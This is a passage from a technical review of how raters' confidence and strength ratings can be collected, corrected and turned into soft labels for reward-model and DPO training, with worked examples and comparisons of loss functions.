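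This guarantee is stronger than those of other peer methods, but it depends on assumptions that often fail for preference data. One answer must be right more often than the other across the whole set, and randomizing which response appears as A makes the two equally common. (Liu and Chen suggest adding tasks with known answers to make one more common.) Raters' errors must also be independent given the right answer. If a confident tone fools most raters on the medicine pair, their shared mistake looks the same as shared knowledge. The method also assumes that a right answer exists, which is not the case for matters of taste.

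Liu and Chen applied the method to seven sets of human judgments and found that it ranked reports much as an answer key would. This result supports using the method to find good raters, but it doesn't show whether people become more honest when their pay depends on the method.

### Double or nothing

In *Double or Nothing*, Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou (2015) have workers answer or skip each question instead of reporting a probability. The project checks a few golden questions hidden among the rest. The bonus doubles for each correct golden answer, stays the same for each skipped one, and drops to zero after a single wrong one.

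Doubling the bonus makes answering worthwhile when a worker is more than 50% sure. On a preference pair, everyone is at least 50% sure of the response they lean toward, so nobody would skip. To set the threshold at 75%, the bonus should be multiplied by 1/0.75, or 4/3. A worker who is 80% sure then expects 0.8 × 4/3 = 1.07 times the current bonus from answering, which is better than skipping. A worker who is 70% sure expects 0.93 times the current bonus and does better by skipping.

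Shah and Zhou prove that no other payment rule gives workers the right incentive to skip questions while paying nothing to those who get all their attempted golden questions wrong. They also extend the rule to several levels of confidence. In preliminary experiments with more than 900 worker-task pairs, error rates fell significantly for the same or lower cost.

Under double or nothing, a rater who is 90% sure of each of five golden answers, and right that often, still loses the whole bonus 41% of the time, so a cautious person will skip more than the rule intends. The bigger problem for soft labels is losing the close pairs and the minority's votes. This would happen if "correct" meant siding with a panel's majority, because Lena would skip the pair or choose A. Double or nothing suits pairs with a verifiable answer, when no label is better than a guess.

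### When payment beats a plain question

Most of the people in these experiments were honest without much encouragement, and the forecasters in the Good Judgment Project improved while being paid a flat fee. A project that asks a clear question about the agreement share, pays fairly for the time and checks for inattention probably already gets most of the benefit a scoring rule could provide. If raters report the wrong number because they can't estimate the share, a bonus won't help them estimate it. In Healy and Kagel's experiment, more than nine in ten teams got the hardest probability question wrong under every payment method.

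A scoring rule is more likely to be worth paying for when raters have something to gain from a false report. They may believe that sounding decisive will keep them on the project, or they may leave a slider at 50% to save time. Even a small bonus for accuracy gives them a reason to report their actual confidence, and makes clear which question they are meant to answer.

In that case the project should use the quadratic rule, score estimates of the agreement share against the votes of a hidden panel, and draw the scored pairs at random. It can put all the bonus money on those pairs. With $1 at stake on each of five scored pairs in a session of 100, a rater who exaggerates every estimate by 20 points loses 20 cents on average, which is small but noticeable. Both research groups' results support keeping the formula off the rating screen, so the instructions can describe the method in words: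 "We will compare some of your estimates with the votes of a separate group of raters. The closer you are, the larger your bonus, so your honest best estimate will earn you the most on average."

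## Can miscalibrated reports be corrected afterwards?

The reports of Omar, the invented overconfident rater, became more useful once the project read his "100%" as 90% and his "80%" as 50%. Correcting real raters' reports this way requires a record of how often other people agree with each rater at each level of confidence.

### Building the record

1. Pick pairs at random from the project's ordinary work and send each one to several raters, without telling them which pairs they share.
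2. For each rater's judgment of a shared pair, draw one of the other raters at random and note whether this peer chose the same response.
3. For each rater and each report level, calculate the share of judgments that the peer matched.
4. Use that share in place of the report on pairs that only this rater judged.

If raters estimate how many of 100 people would choose A, the method is the same, except that step 2 records whether the peer chose A.

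The shared pairs have to be a random sample. If only pairs that look difficult get second opinions, match rates will be low and the corrections will be too severe for ordinary pairs.

Comparing a rater with the panel's majority is less noisy than comparing them with one peer, but it gives a different measure of accuracy. On a pair that splits 70 to 30, a rater who chooses the popular response matches the majority every time but a random peer only 70% of the time. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters when correcting AI classifiers' probabilities. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides a classifier's scores by one number to make its probabilities more or less extreme. In a simulated example where some items split annotators 70 to 30, fitting the correction to majority votes reduced the average gap between confidence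 and accuracy from 3.3 to 1.1 percentage points when accuracy meant matching the majority. When accuracy meant matching a random annotator, the gap grew from 6.3 to 9.6 points.

On the CIFAR-10H photographs, which have about 51 labels each, fitting to majority votes narrowed the gap to a random annotator only from 5.0 to 4.3 points. Fitting to one randomly chosen person's label per photograph narrowed it to 1.5 points, the same as using everyone's labels. One label per photograph is enough because the noise averages out over many photographs. A more flexible correction fitted to majority votes did slightly worse than temperature scaling, so the problem was fitting to majority votes rather than the correction method.

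### Correcting for small samples

Suppose peers matched a rater's "90%" choices in 63 of 90 cases, or 70%. Across all raters, peers match 75% of the choices reported at 90%. Some of the difference may be luck, so the project should move the rater's figure part of the way toward the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage. One way to do it is to add 20 imaginary cases at the average rate, 15 of them matches:

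(63 + 15) / (90 + 20) = 78 / 110 = 0.709.

With 90 real cases, the correction is small. A rater with three matches in three cases would get 18/23, or 0.78, instead of 100%.

The right number of imaginary cases depends on how much raters' true match rates differ. If those rates have mean m and standard deviation s, the number is m(1 − m)/s² − 1. Twenty cases therefore suit a group whose true rates at "90%" have a standard deviation of about 9.4 points. If the raters were more alike, the project should add more cases.

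### How many shared judgments are enough?

The table shows the typical error of three estimates of a rater's true match rate, in percentage points, for this group of raters.

| Shared judgments at that report level | Rater's own rate | Average of all raters | The two combined by shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 9.4 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 9.4 | 2.8 |

With 20 judgments, a correction based on the rater's own record is no more accurate than one based on the group average, though combining the two (shrinkage) helps. With 200, shrinkage makes almost no difference. Each judgment counted here is of a different pair of responses. Comparing one judgment with those of four peers doesn't give four independent cases, because everyone has read the same two responses.

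A usable correction also requires knowing whether a rater's accuracy differs between confidence levels. In Peng and colleagues' study, designers matched the majority 11 points more often when their choice was strong than when it was weak. With 20 judgments at each level, the standard error of this difference is about 14 points, so a project couldn't detect it for one rater. With 200 at each level, the standard error is about 4 points. So 20 judgments per level can correct a rater's general overconfidence, but it takes closer to 200 to show which of the rater's reports deserve more trust.

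For a scale with five levels, collecting 200 judgments at each level requires at least 1,000 shared pairs per rater, which takes 22 hours at 79 seconds a pair. If a rater uses a level in only 5% of reports, reaching 200 judgments at that level takes 4,000 shared pairs. Few projects would pay for this, even though the judgments also serve as training data.

Tao and colleagues needed only about 250 photographs to correct one classifier well, but a project would have to repeat the work for every rater. A project that corrects raters individually should at least know how uncertain each correction is. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014) describes how to calculate confidence intervals for individual workers' error rates. The intervals were fairly accurate even when the method's assumptions didn't hold.

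### Borrowing information from other raters

The simplest alternative is isotonic regression, which fits one curve to all raters' pooled judgments and requires only that a higher report never gets a lower corrected value. Suppose the pooled match rates for reports of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% are 57%, 64%, 62% and 71%. The middle two are out of order, so the project merges them, and if they are equally common both become 63%. Fifty raters who each judge 40 shared pairs supply 2,000 judgments, which is plenty for one curve. But the curve treats everyone's "90%" alike, which would be a serious mistake if raters differ in how they use a scale as much as Peng and colleagues' participants did.

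A project can fit a separate curve for each rater with far fewer judgments if it assumes a simple shape. Temperature scaling, which works for people too, does this by dividing the log odds of every report by a single number, the temperature. A 90% report has log odds of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. Dividing by a temperature of 2.5 gives 0.88, which corresponds to 71%. The same temperature turns 70% into 58% and leaves 50% unchanged. The project has to estimate only one temperature per rater, and it can also shrink that estimate toward the average across raters.

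A project could use one curve for each group of similar raters, as a compromise between one curve for everyone and one for each rater. Parappan and Henao (2026) group judgments by the values behind them in *Labels have Human Values*, using raters' written reasons, a list of values drawn up by experts, or traits such as age and region. For preference pairs, they divide the difference between the two scores by a temperature that the model learns for each group. These temperatures describe how predictable a group's choices are rather than how its members use a confidence scale, but a project could estimate reporting habits by group in the same way.

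### Thresholds for each rater

Strength ratings have no numerical value to put through a curve. For these, statisticians use an ordered-category model. It assumes that a rater perceives the score difference between two responses, s, with some random error, and that the rater's personal thresholds divide the possible differences into bands, one for each category. The probability that the rater picks the category between thresholds l and u is

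sigmoid(u − s) − sigmoid(l − s).

Suppose two raters choose among "A much better", "A better", "B better" and "B much better". A bold rater says "much better" when the perceived difference exceeds 0.5, and a cautious one only when it exceeds 3. On a pair with a true difference of 1, both choose A 73% of the time, but the bold rater says "A much better" 62% of the time and the cautious rater says it 12% of the time.

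The model also lets us infer the true difference from a rater's report. The cautious rater is 4.2 times as likely to say "A much better" when the true difference is 3 as when it is 1. For the bold rater, the ratio is only 1.5, so "A much better" is much stronger evidence of a large difference when it comes from the cautious rater.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* fits a model of this kind to NVIDIA's data and learns the thresholds along with the reward model, but uses the same thresholds for all raters. This can correct a habit that all raters share. When the researchers shifted some or all of the labels by one level, the reward model's average score on a standard test barely changed. But shared thresholds can't correct for differences between raters, such as one being bold and another cautious.

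The researchers also tried adding thresholds to reward models they had already trained. On 448 test pairs, the best of these predicted the exact rating 16% of the time, compared with 30% when the model learned scores and thresholds together. But they had trained all the earlier models with margins, weights or soft labels, which already distort the score differences. The comparison leaves out a reward model trained on ordinary hard labels, so it doesn't show that adding thresholds after training always works this badly.

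*Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) fits thresholds to one person, who expresses the strength of a preference as a number of cards. The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced, so going from one card to two can mean a bigger increase in strength than going from two to three. A minimum gap between neighboring thresholds keeps them from merging.

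Estimating raters' personal thresholds takes less overlap between raters than building a table of match rates. If the project assigns pairs at random, everyone sees a similar mix of differences, so a rater who says "much better" 94% of the time probably has a low threshold for it. But the rater might also be clicking "much better" carelessly, and frequency alone can't distinguish the two. Baba's *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing* describes a model for grading crowd workers' output that gives each reviewer two numbers: a bias toward high or low grades, and a reliability that measures how noisy the grades are. But estimating reliability requires several people to judge the same items.

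A project with hardly any overlap can use only the order of each rater's reports, treating a pair that a rater marked 90% as clearer than one the same rater marked 70%. *ResponseRank* trains on such rankings. The rankings avoid the problem of different scales but don't provide probabilities.

### From a corrected rate to a training label

If a project corrects a rater's "A, 90%" to 0.709 and uses that as the soft label for every such pair, the labels are calibrated to a random peer. Labels calibrated this way reduced a 70% majority to a mean label of 0.532. If 0.709 is the highest corrected value, the reward model also can't learn to predict more than 0.709 for any pair, including those where 90% of people prefer A.

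The ceiling exists because 0.709 is an average over different kinds of pairs. In this invented example, the people running the project know how often the rater reports "A, 90%" on each kind.

| Kind of pair | Share of all pairs | People who prefer A | Chance that the rater reports "A, 90%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly favors A | 25% | 90% | 60% |
| Divided | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Clearly favors B | 25% | 10% | 5% |

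Multiplying the second and last columns gives 0.15, 0.10 and 0.0125, which sum to 0.2625. So when the rater reports "A, 90%", the probability that the pair clearly favors A is 0.15/0.2625, or 57%, and the probability that it is divided is 38%. The expected share of people who prefer A is 0.71.

The last column is the likelihood, the probability of the report given the kind of pair. A project can use it to combine reports properly. If a second rater with the same habits also reports "A, 90%", the expected share rises to 0.82, whereas averaging the two corrected values would leave it at 0.71. If two such raters report "A, 90%" and a third reports "B, 90%", the expected share is 0.69, whereas averaging would give 0.57.

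In reward model training, the ordered-category formula can give the likelihood of a report for any score difference. Training then adjusts the scores to make the observed reports as probable as possible. If many similar pairs receive the reports expected for a 90% majority, the model can learn 90%, even though no single report justifies that much confidence.

A likelihood also separates a rater's reporting habits from their knowledge of the pair. *Using cognitive models to combine probability estimates* points out that some earlier models of forecasters allowed for individual differences in calibration but not in expertise. Two raters may need the same correction on average even if one is much better at distinguishing clear pairs from divided ones.

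### Evidence from crowdsourcing

*Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-reported Confidence Scores* (Oyama, Baba and colleagues, 2013) tested whether correcting workers' reported confidence helps to find the right answers. A hundred workers chose between two names for the bird in each of ten photographs and reported their confidence from 0 to 100. Workers who were more confident on average tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.455), but many were clearly over- or underconfident.

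Oyama and colleagues extended the Dawid-Skene model, which estimates each worker's error rates without an answer key. The model estimates the right answers from the workers' labels, calculates how often each worker departs from them, uses these error rates to improve the estimated answers, and repeats. They added each worker's probability of reporting high confidence when right and when wrong, so a confident report counts for more if it comes from someone who is seldom confident when wrong.

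With five workers per photograph, the version that modelled each worker's confidence habits separately was clearly more accurate than majority voting, the original model or a version with shared habits. With 50 workers, majority voting did just as well. In a second experiment, 42 workers answered 120 general-knowledge questions. With about five answers per question, the version with shared habits did best, and the version with separate habits came second.

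Oyama and colleagues suggest that individual corrections helped less in the second experiment because workers' average confidence varied less (a standard deviation of 0.16, compared with 0.22). This is unlikely to be the full explanation, since they had already converted each worker's reports into "high" or "low" around that worker's own median. The conversion removes most differences in average confidence and leaves mainly the order of each worker's reports. Their results therefore support ranking each rater's own reports at least as much as correcting percentages. The bird experiment also used only ten photographs.

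*Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* (Li and Varshney, 2017) reaches the opposite conclusion, using theory and simulations. In its model, workers answer a few yes-or-no questions about each item, can skip any of them, and report their confidence in a limited number of levels. The weight of a worker's answers depends on how many questions the worker answered and on the crowd's average accuracy, so confidence reports can help only by improving the estimate of that average. They didn't improve it, partly because of rounding. With four levels, the method treats the top level as 87.5% confidence, so the estimate stayed at 87.5% even when nearly every answer was right.

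This shows that confidence doesn't help their weighting rule, but it could still help a different one. Suppose one worker reports the top level for A, and three report the level below, which covers 50–75%, for B. If the workers are right 87.5% and 62.5% of the time and their errors are independent, the odds for A are 7 and the odds for B are (0.625/0.375)³ = 4.6. A is more likely, although it would lose the vote three to one. Li and Varshney note that if workers reported their exact chances of being right, each answer should count in proportion to its log odds. They also point out that letting workers skip questions already captures some of their doubt, which supports giving preference raters an "I can't judge this pair" button.

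The closest test of correcting confidence before training is in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023). Wu and colleagues trained text classifiers on 3,221 tweets about COVID vaccines, sorted into four attitudes, and 1,480 articles debunking COVID disinformation, sorted into ten topics. Annotators had reported their confidence in each label. The researchers converted these reports into probabilities and adjusted them by how often each annotator agreed with others. They kept the unadjusted probability when they had fewer than three cases for an estimate.

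The scores below are macro-F1, which averages performance over the categories. Higher is better.

| Training labels | Vaccine tweets | Disinformation articles |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.2 | 67.1 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 73.1 | 69.0 |
| Soft labels from confidence | 73.7 | 71.1 |
| Soft labels with second choices | 74.5 | Not available |
| Soft labels with corrected confidence | 75.2 | 70.4 |

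Confidence reports helped on both datasets, but correcting them raised the score by 0.7 points on one and lowered it by 0.7 on the other. Results varied a lot between test runs, so neither difference is strong evidence. Much of the gain from the reports appeared even without soft labels, perhaps because the reports broke ties that the majority vote had settled at random. Annotators had confidently agreed on most of the test items, so the scores don't show how well the labels described divided opinion.

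Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to annotators having labelled few of the same cases. This is plausible, since an agreement rate based on three cases has a standard error of about 26 percentage points.

Their formula would also be a poor choice for preference pairs. It multiplies the odds implied by the reported confidence by a measure of how well the rater agrees with others. With many categories, an earlier step lowers the confidence, but with two options that step has no effect. If a rater reports 90% and agrees with peers 70% of the time, the odds become 9 × (0.7/0.3) = 21, so the "corrected" confidence is 95%. The formula counts the rater's judgment twice, once through the reported confidence and again through the agreement rate. Starting from even odds instead gives 70%.

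All three methods assume that each item has a right answer. Baba warns that such methods often fail when most workers are wrong, and that they don't suit questions with several correct answers. On the medicine pair, peers would agree with the raters who chose the dangerous response, and the correction would give those raters' reports more weight.

### Reports that carry no information

A correction can't help with a rater like Ruth, who reported the same confidence every time, because it can't separate pairs that received the same report. Reports that bunch at the ends of the scale have nearly the same problem. Oyama and colleagues cite a study in which more than 60% of people's probability reports were 0% or 100%.

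Reports that vary at random are no more useful than reports that never vary. Suppose peers match a rater's choices 70% of the time whether the rater says 60%, 80% or 100%. The correction turns all three into 0.70, which is accurate on average but adds nothing to the hard labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* found that its reward model's performance held up when every rating was shifted by one level. It also tested harsher noise by replacing some ratings with random ones, which could change which response was marked as better. Performance held up when a quarter of the labels were replaced, but fell when more were.

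A rater whose confidence rises as peer agreement falls is more useful than one whose confidence is unrelated to agreement. Suppose peers match 75% of the choices the rater marks as 60% confident, but only 55% of those marked 90%. Replacing each confidence level with its match rate would correct the order, while a curve that has to rise with reported confidence would give both levels the same value. But with only 20 judgments at each level, a reversal like this could easily be chance.

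A project can check whether the reports are worth correcting by splitting its shared pairs in half. It estimates the corrections on one half, then compares the corrected reports' Brier score on the other half with that of a single match rate for each rater. This requires pooling many raters. If the reports improve the score by only 0.002, as the designers' strength ratings did, the project needs more than a thousand shared judgments in the second half to distinguish the improvement from zero. If the corrected reports don't beat the single rate, the project should train on the choices alone.

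## How do training methods use a graded label?

A rating affects a model only through the loss, a formula that measures how badly the current scores fit a label. Training changes the scores to make the loss smaller. Two developers with the same ratings can train different models if they use different losses, because a loss can treat "much better" as a probability, a distance, or a measure of importance.

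All these losses depend on the gap between the two responses. For a reward model, the gap is r_A − r_B. For DPO, it is

gap = β × (change in log-probability of A − change in log-probability of B),

where each change is relative to the model before this training, and β is a setting the developer picks.

With a hard label for A, the loss is −log sigmoid(gap). Its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the gap grows, is sigmoid(gap) − 1. Training moves the gap against the gradient, with a push of 1 − sigmoid(gap). This push never reaches zero, so no finite gap minimizes the loss on a single pair. In practice, conflicting labels on similar pairs counteract the push, and developers stop training early. Touvron and colleagues trained Llama 2's reward models for one pass through the data because longer training could overfit.

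### The rating as a probability

A soft label p splits the loss between the two possible choices:

loss = −p × log sigmoid(gap) − (1 − p) × log sigmoid(−gap).

A graded label p is the probability that the first response is better, and the gap is the model's score for the first response minus its score for the second. The cross-entropy loss has a gradient of sigmoid(gap) − p with respect to the gap. The gradient reaches zero when the model's probability, sigmoid(gap), equals the label, which happens at a gap of log(p / (1 − p)). If the gap is larger than that, training shrinks it.

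The same formula works for DPO. Khorasani and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their experiments, so a label of 0.9 requires the two log-probability changes to differ by 2.20/0.05 = 44. Each change is summed over the whole response, so the change per token (word fragment) can be small. If both responses have 365 tokens, about the median in their data, making each token of A about 6% more likely and each token of B about 6% less likely is enough.

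Under this loss, a label of 0.5 pulls the two scores together. If the gap between them is 1, the push is −0.23. Pulling them together is right if 0.5 means that raters are evenly divided, but wrong if it means that the rater had no idea.

### The rating as a distance

Llama 2's loss keeps the hard label and subtracts a margin m from the gap:

loss = −log sigmoid(gap − m).

With a margin m, the push on a pair is 1 − sigmoid(gap − m), where the gap is the difference between the two responses' scores. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used margins of 1, 2 and 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". At a gap of 1, a margin of 1 gives a push of 0.50 and a margin of 3 gives 0.88. The margin makes training push harder for longer, but the push never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even for a "slightly better" pair. Touvron and colleagues found that margins split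 their reward model's scores into two groups, and that larger margins did so more strongly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the data grew.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, applied the same idea to DPO and showed that if raters perceive the gap with random error, sigmoid(gap − m) is the probability that the perceived gap exceeds the margin m. Khorasani and colleagues caution that this isn't the probability of a particular rating. With a margin of 3, a perceived gap between −3 and 3 counts for neither response, whereas the ordered-category model for strength ratings assigns a category to every possible gap.

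A margin can also be negative, which weakens the push. In one experiment, Amini and colleagues scored movie reviews from 0 to 2 for positive sentiment and set the margin to the logarithm of the difference between the two reviews' scores. For reviews that score 1.99 and 1.95, the margin is log(0.04) = −3.2, so the push at a gap of zero is 0.04. For scores of 1.95 and 0.05, the margin is 0.64 and the push at the same gap is 0.66. Multiplying all the margins by a larger constant tended to produce more positive reviews but moved the model further from its starting point.

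The margin also needs a unit. Khorasani and colleagues divide the gap by an estimate of each prompt's noise, which they keep between 0.5 and 2. In one version they subtract the margin after dividing, so "much better" requires a gap of 1.5 to 6, depending on the noise. In the other they subtract the margin before dividing, so the required gap is always 3. The rater's instructions don't indicate which version matches what the rater meant.

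### Turning a distance into a probability

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches in a method called MMPO. The method takes a quality difference m and trains on the soft label sigmoid(γ × m), where γ is a constant. The optimum is a gap of exactly γ × m, so the rating still determines how large the gap should be, but training no longer keeps widening it past that point. In one comparison, the gaps on held-out pairs rose sharply in the third pass through the data with hard labels but stayed moderate with MMPO.

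Kim and colleagues chose the value of γ that let the model predict held-out preferences most accurately. Their quality differences came from GPT-4's scores or Reddit votes, so the same γ may not suit a scale on which people rate how strongly they prefer an answer. When Khorasani and colleagues applied MMPO to NVIDIA's ratings, they trained a model with each of four values of γ and kept the value that produced the highest-scoring answers, as judged by a separate reward model.

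| γ | "Slightly better" | "Better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 2.2 (chosen) | 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.9986 |

The chosen labels are hard to believe as statements about raters. In Peng and colleagues' study of phone screens, even "much better" choices matched the majority only 77.7% of the time. The search for γ didn't use agreement between raters, so these soft labels are a tuned setting that happens to lie between 0 and 1.

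### The rating as importance

Wang and colleagues also tried putting the rating in front of the loss:

loss = −w × log sigmoid(gap).

Scaled Bradley-Terry multiplies the loss for each pair of responses by a weight w, which depends on the graded label. Training then widens the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores with a push of w × (1 − sigmoid(gap)). If "slightly better" has a weight of 1 and "much better" a weight of 3, the push at a gap of 1 is 0.27 for "slightly better" and 0.81 for "much better". The weight changes the size of the push but doesn't set a target for the gap.

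*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) starts with a soft label but uses it much like a weight. The method replaces each response's probability with a weighted geometric average of the two responses' probabilities, which simplifies to

loss = −log sigmoid((2p − 1) × gap).

For a label p, the push is (2p − 1) × (1 − sigmoid((2p − 1) × gap)). A label of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a label of 0.5 gives no push, whatever the current gap. This is appropriate when 0.5 means "I can't tell", but the model also learns nothing from a pair on which people are evenly divided.

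The label scales the push unevenly because it also appears inside the sigmoid. At a gap of 1, labels of 0.95 and 0.75 give pushes of 0.26 and 0.19, but once the gap passes about 1.9, the 0.75 label gives the larger push. For any label above 0.5, the push never reaches zero, so weak preferences can still produce large gaps if training continues long enough.

The paper supports this with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers, where the most common answers in the starting data scored low. Training on soft labels fitted the data accurately, but the model's most likely answer was still one of these low-scoring ones. Hard labels and geometric averaging both shifted probability toward high-scoring answers. The paper argues that a model can predict preferences well and still write poor answers, which is a fair warning about judging a method by its predictions. But the example doesn't show that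 calibrated labels are harmful. A developer could learn accurate scores from them and then multiply the scores by a constant, which also shifts probability toward the best answers.

### The same doubt for every pair

Uniform label smoothing ignores the rating and replaces every hard label of 1 with, for example, 0.9. Training then stops at a gap of 2.20 on every pair, including the comma pair, where nearly everyone would agree, and the medicine pair, where the rater was guessing. Smoothing prevents runaway gaps without any confidence reports, so it makes a useful baseline for methods that do collect them. (Papers use the name "conservative DPO" both for this method and for DPO with a separate soft label for each pair.)

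The next table compares the losses on a pair with a gap of 1. The soft labels are the ones Apple uses for its "slightly better" and strongest ratings.

| Loss | Push from "slightly better" | Push from "much better" | Gap where training on this pair stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0.27 | 0.27 | None |
| Soft label, 0.75 or 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 1.10 or 2.94 |
| Margin, 1 or 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | None |
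| Weight, 1 or 3 | 0.27 | 0.81 | None |
| Geometric, 0.75 or 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.26 | None |
| Uniform smoothing, 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 2.20 |

### What happens when raters exaggerate

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A, but when asked how many of 100 raters would choose A, they all answer 90. With soft labels, the model learns a gap of 2.20 instead of 0.85.

Methods that use the grade as a margin or a weight keep each rater's choice in the data, so 30% of the labels still favor B. The equivalent mistake here is for every rater to mark their own choice "much better" when "slightly better" would be accurate. The model settles where the updates from labels favoring A balance those from labels favoring B.

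| Loss | Gap with accurate ratings | Gap with exaggerated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label, 0.7 or 0.9 | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| Margin, 1 or 3 | 1.43 | 3.29 |
| Weight, 1 or 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The exaggeration adds almost two points to the gap under a margin. Even the accurate ratings produce a gap of 1.43, whose sigmoid is 81%, which overstates the share of raters who prefer A. A developer who trains with margins therefore can't assume that the sigmoid of the gap predicts how people will vote.

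Tripling every weight on the pair triples the push from both sides, so they still balance at 0.85. The harm is to predictions on other pairs. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish between two equally common kinds of pair, each with one response longer than the other. In the first kind, 70% of raters prefer the longer response, and in the second, 40% do. With equal weights, the model predicts 55% for both. If raters exaggerate only on the first kind and its weight rises from 1 to 3, the prediction for both becomes (3 × 0.70 + 0.40) / 4 = 62.5%.

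Weights also distort the pair's own label if one side exaggerates more. If A's supporters all say "much better" and B's supporters all say "slightly better", a 70% majority for A counts as 87.5%. Ordinary differences in confidence distort it much less. Weighting votes by the average confidence in Koriat's study of everyday preferences would turn a 70% majority into 71%.

Geometric averaging has no stopping point for the label to shift, but raising the label from 0.7 to 0.9 doubles the push at a gap of zero, from 0.20 to 0.40.

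Developers can also keep the soft label but assume that it may be wrong. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) train on the least favorable label within a certain distance of the reported one, q. If the model currently favors A, they replace q with q − √(ρ × q × (1 − q)), where the developer picks ρ. If it favors B, they add the same amount. With ρ = 0.1, a label of 0.9 becomes 0.805 and the gap stops at 1.42, which is closer to the correct gap of 0.85 than the 2.20 produced by the original label.

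This protection weakens learning when the labels are accurate. A correct label of 0.7 becomes 0.555, so the model learns a gap of only 0.22. Labels between about 0.35 and 0.65 produce no gap, because whichever response the model favors, the adjusted label favors the other. Labels of 0 and 1 stay the same, so the method does not correct the labels of a rater who reports 100% confidence.

### Near-certain labels

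Even a small error in a label can matter if the label is close to 0 or 1. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score and predicts preferences from the differences between scores. If A scores 3 points above C and B scores 2 points above C, then A scores 1 point above B, even if nobody has compared A with B. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that when observed preferences are nearly certain, small changes in them can cause large changes in these inferred preferences.

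In their example, people prefer A to C 99% of the time and B to C 98% of the time. Suppose two training runs both learn the 98% figure exactly, but one learns a value about one percentage point too high for the 99% figure and the other learns a value about one point too low.

| Learned share preferring A to C | Gap between A and C | Gap between B and C | Implied share preferring A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
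| 98.01% | 3.90 | 3.89 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 3.89 | 99.5% |

(The paper gives the last figure as 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%.) The two models look nearly identical on the training pairs, but one puts the preference between A and B at even odds and the other puts it close to certainty.

The probabilities look close only because the scale compresses large gaps near 100%. If A and B each have a share p against C, a small error in A's share changes the prediction for A against B by 1/(4p(1 − p)) times the error. That factor is 1.2 at 70%, about 5 at Apple's top label of 95%, and about 25 at 99%. At the 0.9986 that MMPO assigned to "much better" in Khorasani and colleagues' runs, it is about 184. Few raters could tell 99% from 99.9%, so people can't label that end of the scale precisely enough.

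Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether real language models behave this way by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on made-up preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In every version of the training data, the first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons. They varied how often the second beat the third, and never compared the first with the third. The model's preference probabilities sometimes swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. But some swings happened where the theory doesn't predict them, so the results only partly support it. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases and difficulties in training may have contributed.

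The simplest protection is to cap the labels. Apple's labels stop at 0.95, and Christiano and colleagues capped their model's predictions at the same level. Capping understates nearly unanimous preferences. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest accepting this for general-purpose models but keeping strong preferences for models that only suppress unsafe behavior in a narrow area. They also show that ranking three or more responses at once reduces the sensitivity, though it makes more work for raters.

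Changing the loss can also limit the effect of labels near 1. Identity preference optimization, a variant of DPO, minimizes the squared distance from a fixed target gap. The soft-label version in the geometric-averaging paper makes that target proportional to 2p − 1. Moving a label from 0.98 to 0.9999 raises this target by only 4% but more than doubles the cross-entropy target.

### Matching the loss to the ratings

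Cross-entropy needs soft labels whose average is right for each pair. It suits a project that asks raters what share of people would agree with their choice and has checked their answers against a panel's votes. If a project labels "much better" as 95% only because the phrase sounds that confident, the loss will still train the model to predict 95% for those pairs.

Training with margins depends on their spacing as well as their order, but it doesn't require probabilities. Changing the margins from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2 and 9 keeps the order but greatly increases the gap for "much better". Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on strength ratings doesn't show that the levels are evenly spaced. A project can tune the spacing by testing the resulting models, but this won't correct for raters who use the words differently.

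Weights are the safest choice when a project trusts only the order of its ratings. Their size still matters, since a pair with a weight of 9 has more influence than one with a weight of 3, but an error in the weights doesn't move the optimum for a pair if it affects votes for both responses equally. The project should keep the range narrow and divide each rater's weights by that rater's average, so that someone who ticks "much better" on everything doesn't count three times on every pair. Geometric averaging needs similar precautions and a reliable midpoint, because any pair at 0.5 drops out of training. Only a ranking loss such as *ResponseRank*'s depends on the order of the ratings alone.

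## Do graded labels produce better models?

A loss determines how a graded label changes a model's scores, but only a training experiment can show whether the model improves. It might choose or write better responses, assign probabilities closer to the actual split in people's preferences, or be less prone to over-optimization, where training keeps raising a model's score after people have stopped liking its answers more.

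The source of the labels matters too. In their paper on robust DPO, Kim and colleagues list the usual sources of soft labels as averaged votes from several people, scores from a reward model, and verdicts from a language model acting as judge. They don't list a single rater's stated confidence, and few training experiments use it. The closest equivalent in preference data is the strength ratings in NVIDIA's datasets, which are averages of several raters' answers.

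### Human strength ratings in DPO

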